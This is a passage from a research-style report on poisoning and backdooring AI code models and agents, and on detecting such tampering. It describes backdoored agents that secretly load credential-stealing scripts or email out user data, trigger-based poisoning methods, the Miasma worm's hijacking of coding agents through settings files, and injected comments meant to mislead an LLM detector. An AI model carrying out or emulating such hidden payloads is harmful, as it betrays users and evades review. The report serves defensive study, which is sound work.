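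One demonstration used the coding agent OpenHands with an altered model. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", the agent did so but also added a line that loaded a script from the attacker's server. The script stole login data from people who opened the application. In five trials without the phrase, the generated files were clean. In a second demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details directly to the attacker in all four triggered trials, so the attack did not depend on anyone later using the agent's output.

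These are small demonstrations. A larger test with 567 combinations of user task and attack goal gave more varied results. The hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of cases with one model, 61% with another and 19% with a third, which often ran out of space while reasoning or concentrated on the user's task. Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so a developer can compare it with the original company's version. But many companies customise their templates for good reasons, and a simple comparison would flag those changes too.

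### Ten examples and less than $100

The security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear has shown that altering a model's weights can be cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes Paxton-Fear as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at the company behind the Semgrep scanner. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned an open model to write code in a particular style, which it kept using even when told to stop. Ten training examples were then enough to make a model regularly write code with a flaw that could let outsiders run commands. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

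The flaw also appeared in answers to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas, and larger models were easier to change than small ones. Antipov gives no success rate and no comparison with the model before training, so the experiment is better evidence of what the attack requires than of how well it works. Antipov used ten examples, far fewer than the 25 to 100 with which Bowen and colleagues mostly failed to train a similar behavior. But they mixed theirs into a much larger set of clean examples, whereas someone who publishes a model can choose all of its training data.

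This payload was insecure code, which a developer still has to deploy. Antipov also describes a model by David Kaplan of the security company Origin that acts by itself. When it works on drug development, it secretly sends the user's data out through an email tool.

No attacker is known to have planted such a backdoor in a widely used model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) states that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. It also argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

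## Why code attracts poisoning attacks

Researchers have warned since 2020 that attackers might poison code models. They give several reasons, some much better supported by evidence than others.

### Getting files into the training data

Schuster and colleagues pointed out that dataset builders usually chose repositories by their stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". About 600 stars were enough to put a Python repository among the 5,000 most popular. Any user can star any repository, and several websites sold stars in bulk.

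*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade using records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. It looked for accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same set of repositories within the same few weeks. It found about 6 million suspicious stars and 18,617 repositories that had apparently run a campaign to get them. At the peak, in July 2024, these repositories made up 17% of all those that gained at least 50 stars that month. Sellers charged between $0.10 and $2.00 per star, so 600 stars would have cost between $60 and $1,200.

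Bought stars did little to attract people. Only 78 of the repositories reached GitHub's trending page, and 90% had disappeared from the site by January 2025. But a poisoned file only has to stay online until someone copies it into a dataset, even if no person reads it, and some of these repositories lasted long enough. One looked like a machine learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware, and 175 of its 197 suspicious stars were still there after a year. Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. He and colleagues describe none that aimed to influence a model.

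A repository's stars also matter only to dataset builders who select by popularity. A builder who collects nearly all public code would include an unpopular repository, but along with much more clean code. Openness doesn't set code apart from other training data either, since anyone can publish a web page. If attackers prefer code, it is probably because of what happens to a model's output.

### What one wrong token can do

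A computer executes a wrong token in a program whether or not anyone has understood it, while a false sentence in a chatbot's answer has no effect until someone believes it. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a payload that changes a single word. A Python program looks up a website's internet address by passing the site's name to a system command. If one option is set to "True" instead of "False", the server's command interpreter reads the name. When the program is in use and accepts names from strangers, an outsider can then attach a command to the name and take control of the server.

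Such a line also looks like an honest mistake. Schuster and colleagues chose payloads that programmers already picked by accident. One was the obsolete SSLv3 protocol, which was the default in some of Python's own functions until 2016 and was still common in older code. Oh and colleagues showed two short programs to 238 survey participants, most of them students, and asked which lines were insecure. Of the participants, 41% found the flaw in one program, 18.5% found the flaw in the other, and only 8% found both.

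Even someone who finds the flaw has little reason to suspect an attack. A project's version history links each line to the developer who added it, so the blame falls on the person who accepted the suggestion. Schuster and colleagues note that model weights usually have no such history, which makes tampering with them harder to trace. Other payloads are much harder to pass off as honest mistakes, because developers rarely import an unknown package by accident and never write a command that sends their passwords to a stranger without meaning to.

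### One payload in many programs

An attacker who breaks into one company gains access to one company. A poisoned assistant could put the same flaw into the programs of everyone who uses it. Suppose that developers give the assistant $n$ triggering prompts, that it answers a share $p$ of them with the payload, and that a clean model would have written the same flaw for a share $b$. If a share $a$ of the suggestions ends up in published programs, the attack adds

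$$E = n\,(p-b)\,a$$

flawed programs. With a million triggering prompts, a rise of 10 percentage points and one suggestion in ten surviving to publication, $E$ is 10,000. Accidental flaws vary from program to program, but these would be nearly identical, so one method of exploiting them would probably work on most.

Wide reach also makes discovery more likely. If each flawed program has a chance $d$ of being noticed and reported, the chance of at least one report from $E$ flawed programs is $1-(1-d)^E$. With $d$ at one in a thousand, a report is almost certain for 10,000 flawed programs but has only about a 1% chance for ten. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real attack. A single report would not expose the attack, since it would look like one developer's mistake, but once someone connected several, a single scanner rule could find the rest. An attacker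 who wants to stay hidden for years therefore has reason to choose a narrow trigger and give up most of the victims.

### Whether developers accept the code

The value of $a$ depends on how carefully people check what they receive. Oh and colleagues studied this with 30 professional developers from three companies, who averaged ten years' experience. Each developer had three tasks in Python: encrypting social security numbers, searching a database of students, and looking up a website's internet address. Ten used a completion tool that suggested how to continue a line, ten used a generation tool that wrote code from an English description, and ten had no assistant. Both tools ran a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion parameters, which the researchers had poisoned using TrojanPuzzle. They did not tell the participants that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security.

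The table shows the percentage of developers whose code contained each flaw. The numbers in brackets include only developers whose code had the flaw because they accepted the payload.

| Flaw | No assistant | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or weak encryption key | 44 | 80 (40) | 100 (90) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11 | 30 (30) | 80 (80) |
| SQL injection | 90 | 80 (30) | 90 (90) |
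| Command injection | 20 | 50 (30) | 70 (70) |

Most users of the generation tool only skimmed the code and checked that it worked. Security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight specialists who had an assistant used a secure encryption key, and one said they had no time to think about security.

The completion tool did less harm mainly because its users tended to start from code they found on the web, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted in a finished block. Some of them still accepted insecure suggestions later. One developer had chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted ECB, an insecure one, from the tool while trying to fix an unrelated error. In the survey, 12% of participants said they often trusted code from generation tools, compared with 51% who often or always trusted completion tools. If the developers in the experiment felt the same way, their distrust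 did not protect them from the generation tool's insecure suggestions.

No group in the study used an unpoisoned assistant, so some of the difference between the groups may come from relying on any assistant at all. Oh and colleagues cite two earlier studies of ordinary assistants, one of which found that users wrote significantly less secure code, while the other found no increase in serious flaws. In the database task, nine of the ten developers without an assistant wrote a query open to SQL injection, the same number as with the poisoned generation tool, so the poison may have had no effect. The result for the encryption mode is more convincing, with 80% choosing a weak mode compared with 11%. The tasks were also artificial and paid $12, which gave participants little reason to be careful. Yan and colleagues' smaller study of CodeBreaker had a similar result, with nine of ten programmers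 accepting a payload unchanged.

Both experiments date from when developers mostly accepted short suggestions one at a time. Agents now often deliver a finished change as a pull request, a proposal that others can review before someone merges it into the project. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, AI tools alone reviewed most of the others, and a person helped review only about 16%.

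The same data suggest that maintainers are no more careless with AI-written code than with human-written code. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human ones. Maintainers apparently leave a lot of code unreviewed, whoever wrote it. The figures are imprecise, because they miss changes that a maintainer read carefully and merged without commenting, and they count comments as brief as "thanks" as human reviews.

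Reviewers who do take part are not especially lenient towards agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. According to research cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), popular projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that projects merged most of the pull requests written with Claude Code, but nearly half only after a person had revised them.

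How much review protects against poisoning depends on what reviewers look for. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* lists duplicated work and failed tests among the common reasons for rejection. Neither reason applies to a payload that does its visible job correctly.

### Agents that act without asking

Oh and colleagues' participants had to accept each suggestion before it entered their code. Agents increasingly skip this step. Google says that agents generate 75% of its new code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission and turn these requests off from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions. Almost half of those who use the tool in a terminal have written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow practically anything. An agent with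 such permissions can install a package before the user has seen the package's name.

Anthropic tested whether people approve most permission requests just because nearly all are harmless. It had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so repetition seems to make people less attentive. People are less passive about bigger decisions, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

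In the same test, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did not get worse over the session. Since August 2026, this check has approved or blocked commands by default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic published the figures to justify that change, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the gap is so large that taking the decision away from people doesn't necessarily help an attacker.

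The benefit depends on the payload. The automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment, so it might well stop a backdoored agent from sending passwords to a server. But neither the check nor a permission request would normally draw attention to a weak encryption mode in a project file.

### Passing a flaw on to later models

Code models also help build other models. A poisoned model could affect a successor if its output became training data, or if it wrote flawed code for the software that trains and tests the successor. If either route worked reliably, an attacker who had poisoned one model would not need to repeat the attack on its successors.

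The second route remains a conjecture, because no published experiment appears to have followed a planted flaw from one deployed code model into the next. Boisvert and colleagues, using recorded runs, and Clarke and colleagues, using lists of numbers, showed that one model's output can pass a behavior to another. But the first model's weights were clean in both experiments, and neither experiment used insecure code.

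There is also reason to expect such a flaw to fade. Suppose, as in the frequency formula for planted files, that a model simply reproduces the proportions in its training data. Let $p_g$ be the rate at which generation $g$ writes the payload when the trigger appears. If the previous model wrote a share $s$ of the relevant examples for the next one, and the other examples contain the flaw at a rate $b$, then

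$$p_{g+1} = s\,p_g + (1-s)\,b.$$

Each generation multiplies the attack's contribution to the payload rate by $s$. With $s$ at one half and $b$ at 5%, a payload rate of 90% falls to 47.5% in the next model and about 26% in the one after. The flaw would last much longer if nearly all the examples came from the poisoned model, as they might when a company trains a cheap model to imitate an expensive one. Keeping only successful runs would not help much, because a program with a hidden flaw can still complete its task.

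### Reasons an attacker might not bother

Code is much easier to check than prose. A scanner can compare each line with known flaws, and a test can run the program to see what it does, but no comparable tool can test an article for slant. AI reviewers have made checking code even easier. In Duma and colleagues' data, they took part in 90% of reviews of agents' pull requests, and they can read every line without the lapses in concentration that people have. A planted flaw may therefore have less time to do damage than it would have in 2021.

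An attacker can exploit the limits of these checks. Most tests examine whether a program works, and the agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark often passed such tests with insecure code. An attacker can also run the scanners and AI reviewers on a payload before releasing it, as Yan and colleagues did when they developed CodeBreaker. If the reviewer uses the same poisoned model as the agent that wrote the code, it might miss the flaw, though nobody seems to have tested this.

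Attackers also have less reason to poison a model because they can use the same AI tools to find accidental flaws in existing software. Clean models already write a lot of insecure code, so there are plenty of flaws to find. Planting another SQL injection would often gain an attacker very little, as the database task suggests.

Poisoning gives an attacker more control than relying on the flaws that clean models produce by chance. The attacker knows in advance what the flaw looks like and can use a suitable trigger to target a chosen company. The advantage is greater when the attacker wants the model to suggest a particular package name or malicious command, because clean models almost never produce the chosen one.

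Changes in training may also have removed some ways to poison a model. Model companies now filter the code they scrape, and many also train their agents on recorded runs of their own models, which outsiders cannot write directly. But few of the usual filters would remove a well-written file with one bad line, and Boisvert and colleagues showed that outsiders can still influence recorded runs through hidden text.

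### The Miasma worm

The strongest objection is that attackers have faster methods than poisoning a model. In June 2026, a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself) called Miasma used coding tools to attack their users without altering any model. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* (2026) divides the attack into three waves. In the first two, on June 1 and 3, the worm spread through infected npm packages. In the third, it added files directly to GitHub repositories.

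SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes how the third wave worked. The attacker used a stolen access token to change five of one developer's repositories within 49 seconds, adding a malicious program and settings files that coding tools read when someone opens a project. The settings made Claude Code and Gemini CLI start the program at the beginning of a session, and presented running it to Cursor's agent as a necessary setup step. The editor VS Code could start it without any AI involved. Downloading an infected repository did not start the program, but opening it in one of these tools could. The program then collected passwords and keys for cloud services and GitHub, and used them to infect more repositories.

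A search found 123 infected repositories, which SafeDep listed publicly on June 5. *Miasma Worm* reports that 86 were still infected when SafeDep scanned them again on June 11. Some maintainers had cleaned the main version of their project but missed copies the worm had left in other branches. Nearly all the changes SafeDep examined in the second scan carried a real maintainer's name and a false date, so they did not stand out in the project's history.

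Microsoft was the best-known victim. On June 5, GitHub disabled 73 of the company's repositories, and a Microsoft spokesperson told The Hacker News (2026) that it was investigating "potential malicious content". The number infected is less clear. NSFOCUS counts all 73 as part of the attack, while ComplexDiscovery's *When the worm targets the assistant* cautioned on June 7 that public evidence did not show whether the disabled repositories contained the files that run in AI tools. SafeDep names two Microsoft repositories where it found such files. Microsoft later said the disabled repositories were back online after a review, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026).

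This method has clear advantages over poisoning for an attacker who wants to run commands on developers' computers. Someone who plants training files has to wait for a company to collect them, train a model and release it, and may never learn whether the attack worked. Miasma's files were ready to run as soon as a developer opened the project, and the stolen passwords showed the attacker that they had run. The method is also easy to copy. Dataminr, a security company, reports that the worm's source code is now public and targets 15 AI coding agents.

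Poisoning still has two advantages. It requires no stolen account, and a backdoor in a model's weights is harder to remove than a settings file. The two methods could also be combined. Two of the repositories that Miasma infected had 1,225 and 1,718 stars, so a thief with the same access could add poisoned files to a popular project without buying stars. SafeDep's reports mention no attempt to do this.

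As of late 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker deliberately poisoned a deployed code model. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises a September report in which Google's threat researchers describe a criminal group that infects packages, hides files in the folders that coding assistants use, and sells stolen logins for AI services. The summary does not mention poisoned training data. The closest known case is still the cryptocurrency wallet theft of 2024, but those thieves may not have been trying to influence a model.

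## Finding poisoned files in training data

A company that trains a code model can look for planted files before training begins. The simplest check is static analysis, but attackers can evade its rules by rewriting the payload, as in CodeBreaker, or moving it into a comment, as in COVERT. Researchers have also tried methods that do not depend on knowing the flaw. Some look for files that a trained model processes differently from the rest, while others look for odd words or repeated text.

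### Looking inside the model

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need a model trained on the suspect data. The defender runs each training example through this model and records its internal activity as a list of numbers, called a representation. A model that has learned a backdoor must have some internal feature that responds to the trigger. Both methods work only if this feature makes the representations of poisoned examples distinguishable from those of clean ones.

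Activation clustering compresses the model's last hidden layer representation of each example to a few numbers, then uses them to sort the examples into two groups. It flags one group, usually the smaller, as poisoned. It forms two groups even when all the data is clean.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead. Let $R(x_i)$ be the representation of example $x_i$, $\bar{R}$ the average representation, and $v$ the direction, one unit long, in which the representations vary most. The score is

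$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers. Four clean files lie at (0, 1), (0, −1), (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and a poisoned file lies at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0), and the files vary most in the first number, so $v = (1, 0)$. The clean files score 4, 4, 1 and 25, and the poisoned file scores 64, so the method removes it first. If the poisoned file lay at (0, 0), the average would be (0, 0) and the clean files would score 0, 0, 9 and 9. The poisoned file would score 0, so the method would keep it and discard clean files.

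The method worked well on image classifiers. Tran and colleagues added a small mark to pictures of one kind of object and labelled them as another, for example planes as birds. The mark was the best clue to the wrong label, so the model learned to respond to it strongly. As few as 250 such pictures, added to a class of 5,000, were enough for the attack to succeed. After they screened the data and retrained the model, its error rate on marked pictures was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

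Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method is sure to work. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within the clean or poisoned group in any direction, the average representations $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ of the two groups must satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The averages must lie about 8$\sigma$ apart when 10% of the data is poisoned, and about 55$\sigma$ apart when 0.2% is poisoned, the share in Aghakhani and colleagues' main experiment. The constant in the formula is loose, so the method can succeed at smaller distances, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

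Poisoned examples are hard to find when they overlap with clean ones, even if they make up a large share of the data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes tests on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The detection method flagged 135 images in each set, but in most sets none of the flagged images was poisoned.

### Early tests on code models

Schuster and colleagues tried both methods on their own attacks in 2021. They gave the defender access to some of the attacker's files, which is an unrealistic advantage. The table shows the percentage of clean and poisoned files that each method flagged.

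| Model and payload | Activation clustering (clean / poisoned) | Spectral signatures (clean / poisoned) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB, all projects | 81.0 / 86.0 | 83.2 / 80.0 |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, all projects | 45.0 / 75.0 | 48.8 / 43.0 |
| GPT-2, ECB, targeted | 41.2 / 92.3 | 89.8 / 82.7 |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, targeted | 42.9 / 73.0 | 57.2 / 57.0 |
| Pythia, ECB, all projects | 87.5 / 100.0 | 54.8 / 39.0 |
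| Pythia, SSLv3, all projects | 33.6 / 100.0 | 20.5 / 98.0 |
| Pythia, ECB, targeted | 54.9 / 100.0 | 50.1 / 42.3 |
| Pythia, SSLv3, targeted | 44.5 / 99.7 | 17.8 / 100.0 |

Activation clustering found most of the poisoned files but also flagged at least a third of the clean ones. Spectral signatures did worse. In six of the eight tests they flagged a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones, so deleting the flagged files would have slightly raised the proportion of poisoned files in the data.

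Poor settings may explain some of these failures. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the method on code-summarization models that had been poisoned to describe any code containing a trigger as safe. Researchers who apply spectral signatures to code usually score each example along the ten main directions of variation instead of one. Le and colleagues found settings that weakened the attack more than the usual ones did in five of nine tests. In one test, the attack's success rate after screening and retraining was 4.29%, compared with 100% under the usual settings.

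The best settings depended on how much of the data was poisoned, which a defender does not know. With 1% poisoned, the attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the method used three or fewer directions, but 10.8% of the time when the method used ten or more. With 5% or 10% poisoned, fewer directions worked slightly better. Le and colleagues chose the best settings by retraining the model each time and measuring the attack's success, which requires knowing the trigger. In a small test of the improved settings on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack still succeeded 12.5%, 50% and 100% of the time for three kinds of trigger.

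### Odd words and repeated files

Another approach is to look for the trigger in the text of the files. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents KillBadCode, which is based on the idea that planted triggers make code less natural. It trains a simple language model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 clean pieces of code. It then deletes each token of each suspect file in turn and measures how much more predictable the rest of the file becomes. KillBadCode adds up these gains for each token across the dataset, treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and discards every file that contains one. Adding up the gains is important because it helps distinguish planted tokens, which stand out in many files, from ordinary but unusual names, which can stand out in one.

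In 20 tests with 1% of the data poisoned, KillBadCode found every poisoned file and wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 23.4% of the clean ones. The paper's abstract gives an average false-positive rate of 8.30%, but the 20 results average 6.8%. Activation clustering and spectral signatures found fewer than half of the poisoned files in nearly every test.

However, the triggers in these tests were easy to notice. One was the fragment "rb" added to a name, and another was a condition that could never be true. An ordinary Flask function would probably look natural. The method also does not cover triggers in comments. Sun, Chen and colleagues also tried the common word "get" as a trigger. The code still looked natural, but the attack was weaker, presumably because many clean files also contain that word.

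Planted code can also look normal if it comes from real programs. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) insert harmless fragments of real code into files to make the files less useful to anyone who trains on them without permission. They report that this protection withstood several screening methods, including KillBadCode. They were not trying to plant flaws, so the result is only indirect evidence about attacks.

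Dataset builders can also search for near-identical files, although Rubel and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid making copies, though this makes the attack somewhat less successful. Unusually large repositories are another possible sign of poisoning. Only 1.5% of repositories were as large as one that held all 800 of Schuster and colleagues' poisoned files. But repositories of that size contained about 42% of the code, so a builder could not just leave them out. An attacker could also spread the files over several accounts.

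Schuster and colleagues also checked whether poisoned files aimed at one project resemble that project's own code. A similarity tool matched an average of 42 lines between the project and the poisoned files, fewer than the 46 it matched between the project and randomly chosen files. They expected better results from searching the training data for text that identifies the project, since outsiders' files rarely contain it. A company with access to the data could search for its own name and packages, but a dataset builder could not do this for every possible victim.

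### When the attacker adds no trigger

An attacker can poison training data without leaving anything unusual in the request or the code around the flaw. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues did this by swapping safe answers for unsafe ones. In *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code*, Improta (2024) calls such attacks triggerless because the attacker adds nothing to the request. Improta's example is a C program in which the attacker replaces `fgets` with `gets`, which, unlike `fgets`, doesn't limit how much input the program reads.

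*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested static analysis and spectral signatures, which Improta had earlier suggested as possible defences, along with activation clustering. The tests used 1,200 pairs of requests and Python answers and three small, now old models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. The table shows precision (the percentage of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the percentage of poisoned examples that were flagged). The last row gives the results expected from flagging a tenth of the examples at random.

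| Method | 5% poisoned (precision / recall) | 20% poisoned (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 30 / 58 | 80 / 62 |
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 5 / 10 | 3 / 2 |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 14 / 28 | 50 / 25 |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 7 / 8 | 25 / 12 |
| Random choice | 5 / 10 | 20 / 10 |

With CodeBERT, spectral signatures did no better than chance when 5% of the examples were poisoned, and worse than chance when 20% were. Activation clustering was also unreliable. Its best F1 score (which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1) was 0.40, compared with 0.70 for Semgrep. One version flagged 61% of the examples when none was poisoned.

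The results differ because every poisoned picture in the image attack contained the same mark, which the model needed to predict the wrong label, so the poisoned pictures shifted in a common direction. The poisoned code examples have no such feature in common. Improta's spectral signatures also used the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the request. Since the attacker does not change the request, a given model produces the same encoder output, and so the same score, whether the answer is safe or unsafe. The scores can only reflect what the request is about. CodeT5+ may have done better than chance because all the poisoned examples concerned tasks where security matters.

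Semgrep, which scans the answer itself, did best but still missed about 40% of the poisoned examples. Its false alarms fell from 91 on clean data to 38 when 240 safe answers were replaced with vulnerable ones. The other 53 must have come from those 240 safe answers, so Semgrep had flagged 22% of them, compared with 4% of the rest. It seems to react to security-sensitive code in general as well as to real flaws.

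### The cost of false alarms

Poisoned files are so rare that even an accurate detector flags mostly clean ones. Suppose that 160 of 80,000 files are poisoned, and that a detector finds all of them but also flags 5% of the clean files. There are 79,840 clean files, so it flags 3,992 of them, or about 25 for each poisoned file. If it finds only half of the poisoned files, the number rises to about 50. In general, if a share $p$ of the files is poisoned and the detector flags a share $r$ of the poisoned files and a share $f$ of the clean ones, the number of clean files discarded for each poisoned file found is

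$$\frac{f\,(1-p)}{r\,p}.$$

If 250 of 10 million files were poisoned, a detector with the same 5% false-positive rate would discard about 2,000 clean files for each poisoned one, even if it caught every poisoned file. In the first example, the detector would need a false-positive rate below 0.2% to discard fewer clean files than poisoned ones.

Published precision figures can hide this problem. In one test, KillBadCode wrongly flagged 3.81% of the clean files, and the paper gives its precision as 96.42%. That would be about right if half of the files were poisoned, but only 1% were in the experiment, so only about 21% of the flagged files would be poisoned.

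A company with plenty of data may not mind losing 5% of it. Models trained on data that KillBadCode had screened did about as well at their normal tasks as models trained on the unscreened data. But checking thousands of flagged files by hand is expensive, and false alarms do more harm if they remove secure examples of the choice under attack. In the simple frequency model from earlier, the odds of the payload are $n_p / n_s$, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of secure ones. Screening multiplies these odds by

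$$\frac{1-r}{1-f_s},$$

where $f_s$ is the share of the secure examples that the detector discards by mistake. With a recall of 62% and an $f_s$ of 22%, as in Improta's Semgrep results, the odds fall by about half. Without the false alarms, they would fall by 62%.

### Tracing a harmful suggestion to its source

The search becomes much easier once someone has seen the payload. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present CodeTracer, which starts from a harmful suggestion that a user has reported and looks for the fine-tuning files responsible. It works in three steps:

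1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the user's code and the harmful suggestion. It writes a structured description of the flaw, including the unsafe lines and other ways to write them.
2. CodeTracer splits every training file into functions and uses an embedding model to compare each function with the unsafe lines. A file's score is the similarity of its closest function, so adding harmless functions to a file doesn't lower its score. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
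3. The language model compares each of these files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The company needs the complete fine-tuning data, the reported suggestion, and the code that led to it. It doesn't need to know the attacker's method or how many files were poisoned, and it doesn't need records of how training changed the weights.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on CodeGen models poisoned to suggest three flaws: the unsafe Flask template, disabled certificate checks, and a server that accepts connections from every network. They used eight attacks, including the open attack, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and three versions of CodeBreaker. Each dataset had 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, except that TrojanPuzzle used 140 poisoned files. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones.

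CodeTracer raises few false alarms partly because it can never flag more than 500 files. In most tests it still flagged more clean files than poisoned ones. Some of the clean files may have been flagged because they contain the same flaw by accident, since the last step checks whether a file shows the unsafe behaviour, not whether it influenced the model. Removing the flagged files cut the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less.

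Methods that searched without a reported suggestion did far worse on the Flask flaw. CodeQL missed 53% of the openly poisoned files and all of those from COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. A language model used to find poisoned files missed between 62% and 89%, depending on the attack. The open attack succeeded 52% of the time with only 20 poisoned files, so a screening method that caught 140 out of 160 could still leave enough for the attack to work.

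Gao and colleagues also tried to defeat CodeTracer. Padding the malicious functions with unrelated code raised the share of missed files to 5%. Comments telling the language model to ignore the code next to them had little effect, with 2% missed. CodeTracer missed at most 2% when the researchers increased the clean data to 8 million files.

All these tests depend on a user recognising the harmful suggestion and reporting it honestly. Most of the developers who used poisoned assistants in Oh and colleagues' study accepted insecure code without noticing the flaw, so a report might come late or never. Someone could also report a fabricated suggestion, and Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review the reports. A company that downloaded a poisoned model usually has no training data to search, so it has to test the model instead.

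## Testing and repairing a poisoned model, and checking its code

People who download a model usually get its weights and some benchmark scores, but not its training data. Customers of a hosted assistant can only send prompts and read the answers.

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark can reveal a backdoor only if one of its prompts contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a share $p$ of ordinary prompts, the chance that none of $n$ test prompts contains it is $(1-p)^n$. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 1,000, this chance is 85% with HumanEval's 164 problems. Even if a test prompt contains the trigger, the benchmark may miss the backdoor, because most coding benchmarks only check whether a program works, and programs with security flaws often work.

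A tampered model can also score about as well as the original. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) made three open models produce a chosen command by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that help turn a model's input into its output. They tested one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, without the trigger. The original completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two altered versions completed 37 each. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a school mathematics contest, the original got 65.8% of its answers right, and the altered versions got 65.4% and 65.8%. Each terminal task was attempted only once, so the four-task difference could easily be chance. A buyer who has never seen the original also has no scores to compare against.

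### Scanning a code model through its answers

CodeScan, a detector by Yan and colleagues, needs only to send the model prompts and read its output. The user names the types of flaw to look for and, for each type, supplies about 20 unfinished pieces of code that a clean model would complete safely. For the Flask flaw, each piece stops just before the line that renders the template.

CodeScan relies on a finding from earlier research. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of its payload, it will probably write the rest, even without the trigger. CodeScan therefore tries every token in a vocabulary as a possible first token:

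1. It adds the token to the end of all 20 prompts and collects a continuation for each.
2. It removes comments and replaces names, values and arguments with placeholders, so that two lines that differ only in a file name count as the same. It then compares the continuations line by line and groups those with the same structure.
3. If one structure keeps recurring, CodeScan puts the most common original values back in place of the placeholders. This matters because a single setting can decide whether a connection is safe.
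4. GPT-5 mini checks whether the resulting code contains the flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and shows the payload. If not, it tries the next token.

A structure counts as dominant if it occurs in more than five continuations and at least twice as often as the next most common one. When no structure meets this standard, CodeScan measures how evenly the continuations are spread over the $K$ groups. With a share $p_i$ of them in group $i$, it computes the entropy

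$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when all groups are the same size. If $H$ is above 85% of the maximum, CodeScan stops at that line and keeps only what the continuations had in common before it. Otherwise it follows the two largest groups. Groups of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1 have a clear winner. Groups of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 have an entropy of 2.30 out of a possible 2.32, so the comparison ends there.

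Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on their 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters each and on 27 clean ones. The payloads were the unsafe Flask template, disabled certificate checks, and a server that accepts connections from every network. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the correct payload from 81. It also flagged two of the clean models (7.4%). Scanning a poisoned model for one type of flaw took about an hour on average.

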